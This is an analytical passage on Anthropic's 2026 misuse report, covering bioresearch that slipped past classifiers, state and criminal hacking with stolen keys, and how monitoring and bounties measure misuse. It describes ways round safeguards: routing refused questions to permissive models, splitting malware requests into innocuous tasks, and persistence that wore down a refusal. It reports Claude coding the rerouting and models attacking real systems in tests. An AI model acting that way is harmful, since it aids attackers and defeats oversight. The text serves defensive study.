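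In September 2026 Anthropic published its most detailed account so far of people misusing its models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of them involved biology:

| Work | How the user reached Claude | What the biological classifier did |
|---|---|---|
| Funding application to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | A platform that hid its users' location | Blocked the requests |
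| Study of how bird flu adapts to mammals | A rented US server | Nothing, because the researcher used weaker models |
| Funding application to study how poxviruses evade immunity | A reseller with more than a dozen customers | Allowed it, because the aim was to weaken the virus |
| Catalogue of venom toxins, with software to redesign them | From a country that Anthropic does not serve | Mostly allowed it |
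| Redesign of toxins for a national research programme | From a country that Anthropic does not serve | Mostly allowed it |

These users were working scientists, not the novices in Anthropic's main threat model, and several had links to state or military institutions. Anthropic designed its classifiers to keep novices from learning how to make known weapons, so it deliberately allowed much of the research on new toxins, which could lead to painkillers as well as poisons. In three of the five cases, the user did not need a jailbreak, so Anthropic could not have learned about those cases by measuring jailbreak resistance, however accurately.

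The classifier worked in the chikungunya case, but its success was limited. The request came through a platform used by dozens of life scientists, whose developers had built it to send a question to a competitor's model whenever Claude refused it. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days and soon changed the platform to send biology questions straight to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the developers described it as a way to deal with excessive refusals. Researchers on the platform continued the virus project, and Claude helped edit their results.

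That case offers a rare check on how much time a ban adds to evading safeguards. The operator already had resellers and false identities available, and needed only days to recover from losing every account that Anthropic could find. A lone novice would probably take longer to replace an account, but someone who bought access from the platform would have left that work to its operator.

The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Claude Haiku 4.5, which lack the stronger classifiers. Anthropic estimates that the models provided mostly clerical help with planning and data analysis, and concludes that the classifiers on its better models forced the researcher to use these weaker ones. But Anthropic describes no failed attempt to use a better model, and the researcher may instead have chosen Sonnet 4 because it was cheap or familiar.

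#### How strong is the evidence?

Anthropic does not claim that any of the five scientists meant to cause harm. It names no countries or institutions and leaves out many of the biological details, because identifying the scientists could put them in danger. This is a good reason, but without those details outsiders cannot judge whether the research was as worrying as Anthropic suggests. Researchers studying vaccines or natural outbreaks might do much of the same work.

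The known violations were mostly of access rules. Anthropic banned the two toxin researchers for using Claude from countries where it isn't offered. A scientist doing the same work in a supported country would not have broken that rule, so these cases can't show whether dangerous research is more common in unsupported countries.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people read the cases. It concludes that developers should offer advanced biology only to trusted users and keep data for longer, both policies it was already adopting. WDBO reports that Anthropic published the account while planning to sell shares to the public, and two days after one of its researchers announced his resignation over irresponsible AI development. The timing is a reason for someone outside the company to examine the evidence, though it doesn't make the cases false.

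Anthropic treats the cases as evidence that state-linked scientists go to considerable trouble to use Claude for research with possible military uses, but not as evidence that Claude is about to cause a biological attack. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, so a risk estimate should not count all of them as attempts to build a weapon.

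### State hackers, criminals and stolen keys

The evidence of harm is much stronger for computer crime, because there are victims. One group, whose methods matched those of a known Russian state operation, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It used AI to run much of the work, including changing its malware whenever a security product detected it. Microsoft had separately described one of the group's methods in July 2026, so this case, unlike the biological ones, has some support from outside Anthropic.

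Another group, probably based in Changsha, China, targeted about 50 organisations and kept a search for software flaws running while its members were away. Two of the members were undergraduates, which fits the finding from Anthropic's 832 banned accounts that a person's technical skill is a poor guide to how dangerous they are.

Suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, took more than a terabyte from one technology company. They also stole API keys from their victims and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against political parties and media organisations using only stolen keys, mixing his requests with those of the keys' real owners.

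A red team can't legally do any of this, so a developer has to guess how much it helps an attacker. These cases suggest it can help a great deal. A thief with a stolen key gets computing power at the victim's expense, and the activity appears under the victim's name. If the developer bans the account, the victim loses access and the thief moves on to another key.

Most customers have no exemption from the classifiers, however, so someone who steals one of their keys is still subject to them. Exempt customers' keys are far more useful to a thief, so Anthropic looks for leaks of those in particular.

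One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Every attempt to reach the model failed. This is mildly encouraging, but the contractors who got into Mythos Preview that spring did so through one flaw in a supplier's platform.

The cases also show that tests with single requests can mislead. When one Iranian user asked Claude directly for malicious software, it refused nine out of ten obviously harmful requests. Its safeguards were less consistent when he divided the work into ordinary-looking programming tasks and spread them over several short sessions. A developer that tested only the direct requests would report a refusal rate of 90% and miss the method that worked better. In another case, Claude at first refused to help with surveillance in China but gave in when the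 user kept asking.

Anthropic found no malicious activity on its Fable or Mythos models in these cases, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers. This is weak evidence that the models' stronger safeguards work, since only selected users had access to the Mythos models and Fable 5 was available to the public for only about two of the nine months, partly because Anthropic had to withdraw it in June.

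### When a refused user goes elsewhere

An attacker who can't get an answer from one model can try another. The chikungunya platform did this automatically, and the bird flu researcher managed without the better models. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to design a national surveillance system that runs entirely on models stored on local computers. Anthropic banned his account, but the ban didn't affect the system he had already delivered.

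People who use AI for computer crime have alternatives too. Anthropic describes brokers who sell stolen API keys and login sessions to attackers. Anyone can download attack software such as PentAGI, which reproduces much of what a suspected state-sponsored group built around Claude in 2025. An attacker might be able to combine such software with a cheap open-weight model. If cheap models are good enough, stronger safeguards on the best hosted models will do little to stop these attacks.

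A reseller makes several safeguards less effective. The reseller in the poxvirus case passed on tens of thousands of messages from unrelated customers within days. These messages would all come from one account, and most would be harmless, which makes it harder for a system that suspends accounts for repeated suspicious requests to work. A ban would inconvenience everybody, but the reseller could restore access by opening a new account, without the customers having to do anything.

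Buyers take some risk too. One group advertised discounted access to Claude but connected customers to a different model and stole their passwords. An attacker who buys from such a seller may get worse answers than he expects and may not realise it.

Developers can include substitution in the uplift model. In the worked example, the average attacker has a 1.70% chance of success with the unsafeguarded model and a 0.38% chance when safeguards slow the work. Suppose attackers who meet those safeguards can switch to another company's model that gives them a 1% chance. The safeguards then reduce the chance from 1.70% to 1%, about half the reduction the developer calculated. The developer's own model may add very little risk, but the public is less safe than the developer's calculation implies.

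Substitution also makes a fall in misuse hard to interpret. If a developer improves its classifiers and catches half as many attackers the next month, it may have discouraged them, or they may have moved to a model whose developer isn't looking for them. Developers could tell which happened more often if they shared their findings. Anthropic shared what it found about the chikungunya platform with the other companies whose models were involved, which could then look for the same users in their own logs.

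### Why detected misuse is a biased sample

Detected cases of misuse underrepresent attackers who hide well. Suppose that 100 careful and 100 careless attackers use a model, and the developer catches 10% of the careful ones and 60% of the careless ones. Only 10 of its 70 cases will involve careful attackers, though they make up half of all the attackers. Anthropic recognises this problem in biology, where it regards openly stated harmful intent as a sign that someone is not very sophisticated.

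Publication introduces a bias in the opposite direction. Anthropic chose to publish its most notable and novel cases, and says they are not typical. Readers therefore see the most striking part of a sample that was already missing many of the best-hidden attackers. The published cases show that certain kinds of misuse happen, but not how common each kind is.

The misuse a developer finds also depends on how it searches. Anthropic's 30-day sweep covered institutions linked to hostile states, so it could not have found a lone novice in a supported country. None of the five biological cases involves a novice. The safeguards may have discouraged novices, few novices may have tried, or Anthropic may have missed them or left them out of the published cases. Each explanation implies a different number of attempts per year, and the published cases don't help distinguish between them.

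#### Monitoring

Monitoring comes closest to observing attackers at work, but only if the developer keeps the data. The contractors' missing logs did not prevent a later review, because Anthropic still had the conversations. The chikungunya platform used a service that kept no data, which hid what its users were asking.

ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes Anthropic's plan to move towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models. The company has caught several attackers using stolen accounts only by looking at many requests together, since no single request looked harmful. Customers who chose Claude because it kept nothing may object. Even 30 days may be too short for a biological project. An attacker who made 40 requests over four months would have only about ten on record at any time.

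Developers can't examine everything closely, so they also need to know how much they sample. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic's monitoring of its own internal traffic covered 0.2% of one category, and that all the incidents in which its models attacked real systems during tests were in that category. If a developer checks 0.2% of exchanges at random, it has an 18% chance of seeing at least one exchange from a project of 100, and an 86% chance for a project of 1,000.

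Those incidents involved models acting without a human attacker, but they show how long a serious event can go unnoticed. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic discovered them only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. The office of US Representative Casar has asked whether Anthropic can confirm that the three incidents it found among 141,006 test runs were the only ones.

#### Bounties and dark-web searches

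A bounty can show that a jailbreak exists and how long the developer takes to fix it. It gives almost no information about whether anyone has used the jailbreak to cause harm. If a bounty participant and an attacker find the same method, the developer learns about the method from the participant and may never find out about the attacker.

Anthropic pays firms to search criminal forums. When they find a jailbreak for sale, they learn roughly what it is worth to buyers, and Anthropic can compare that with the budget in its threat model. If they find nothing, the best sellers may still be dealing privately with people they know. The firms could test their searches by having a colleague secretly offer a fake jailbreak on several forums, then counting how many of the offers they find.

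#### Incident reports

Victims, police and security companies can discover attacks that a developer missed, including those by attackers who used several models. But they usually see only the result, so a company that loses its customer records may never learn whether the thief used an AI model. A failed attempt to make a weapon may leave no victim to report it. Incident reports are therefore more useful for computer crime than for the biological attacks that the strongest safeguards are meant to prevent.

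Developers could use incident reports to estimate how much misuse they miss. Suppose a developer's monitoring finds 40 criminal operations in a year, and investigators independently trace 20 operations to the same model. If ten operations appear on both lists, monitoring caught half of those that the investigators found. If it also caught half of all operations, the true total is about 80. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, from how many tagged fish they catch a second time.

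The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an operation more likely to be on the other. Careless attackers are easier for both developers and investigators to find, so the overlap will usually be too large and the estimated total too low. Developers would also have to share their lists with investigators, and enough victims would have to report what happened. For computer crime, the method could replace part of the experts' guesswork about the number of attacks. For biological weapons, both lists would probably be almost empty, so the developer would still depend on the experts.
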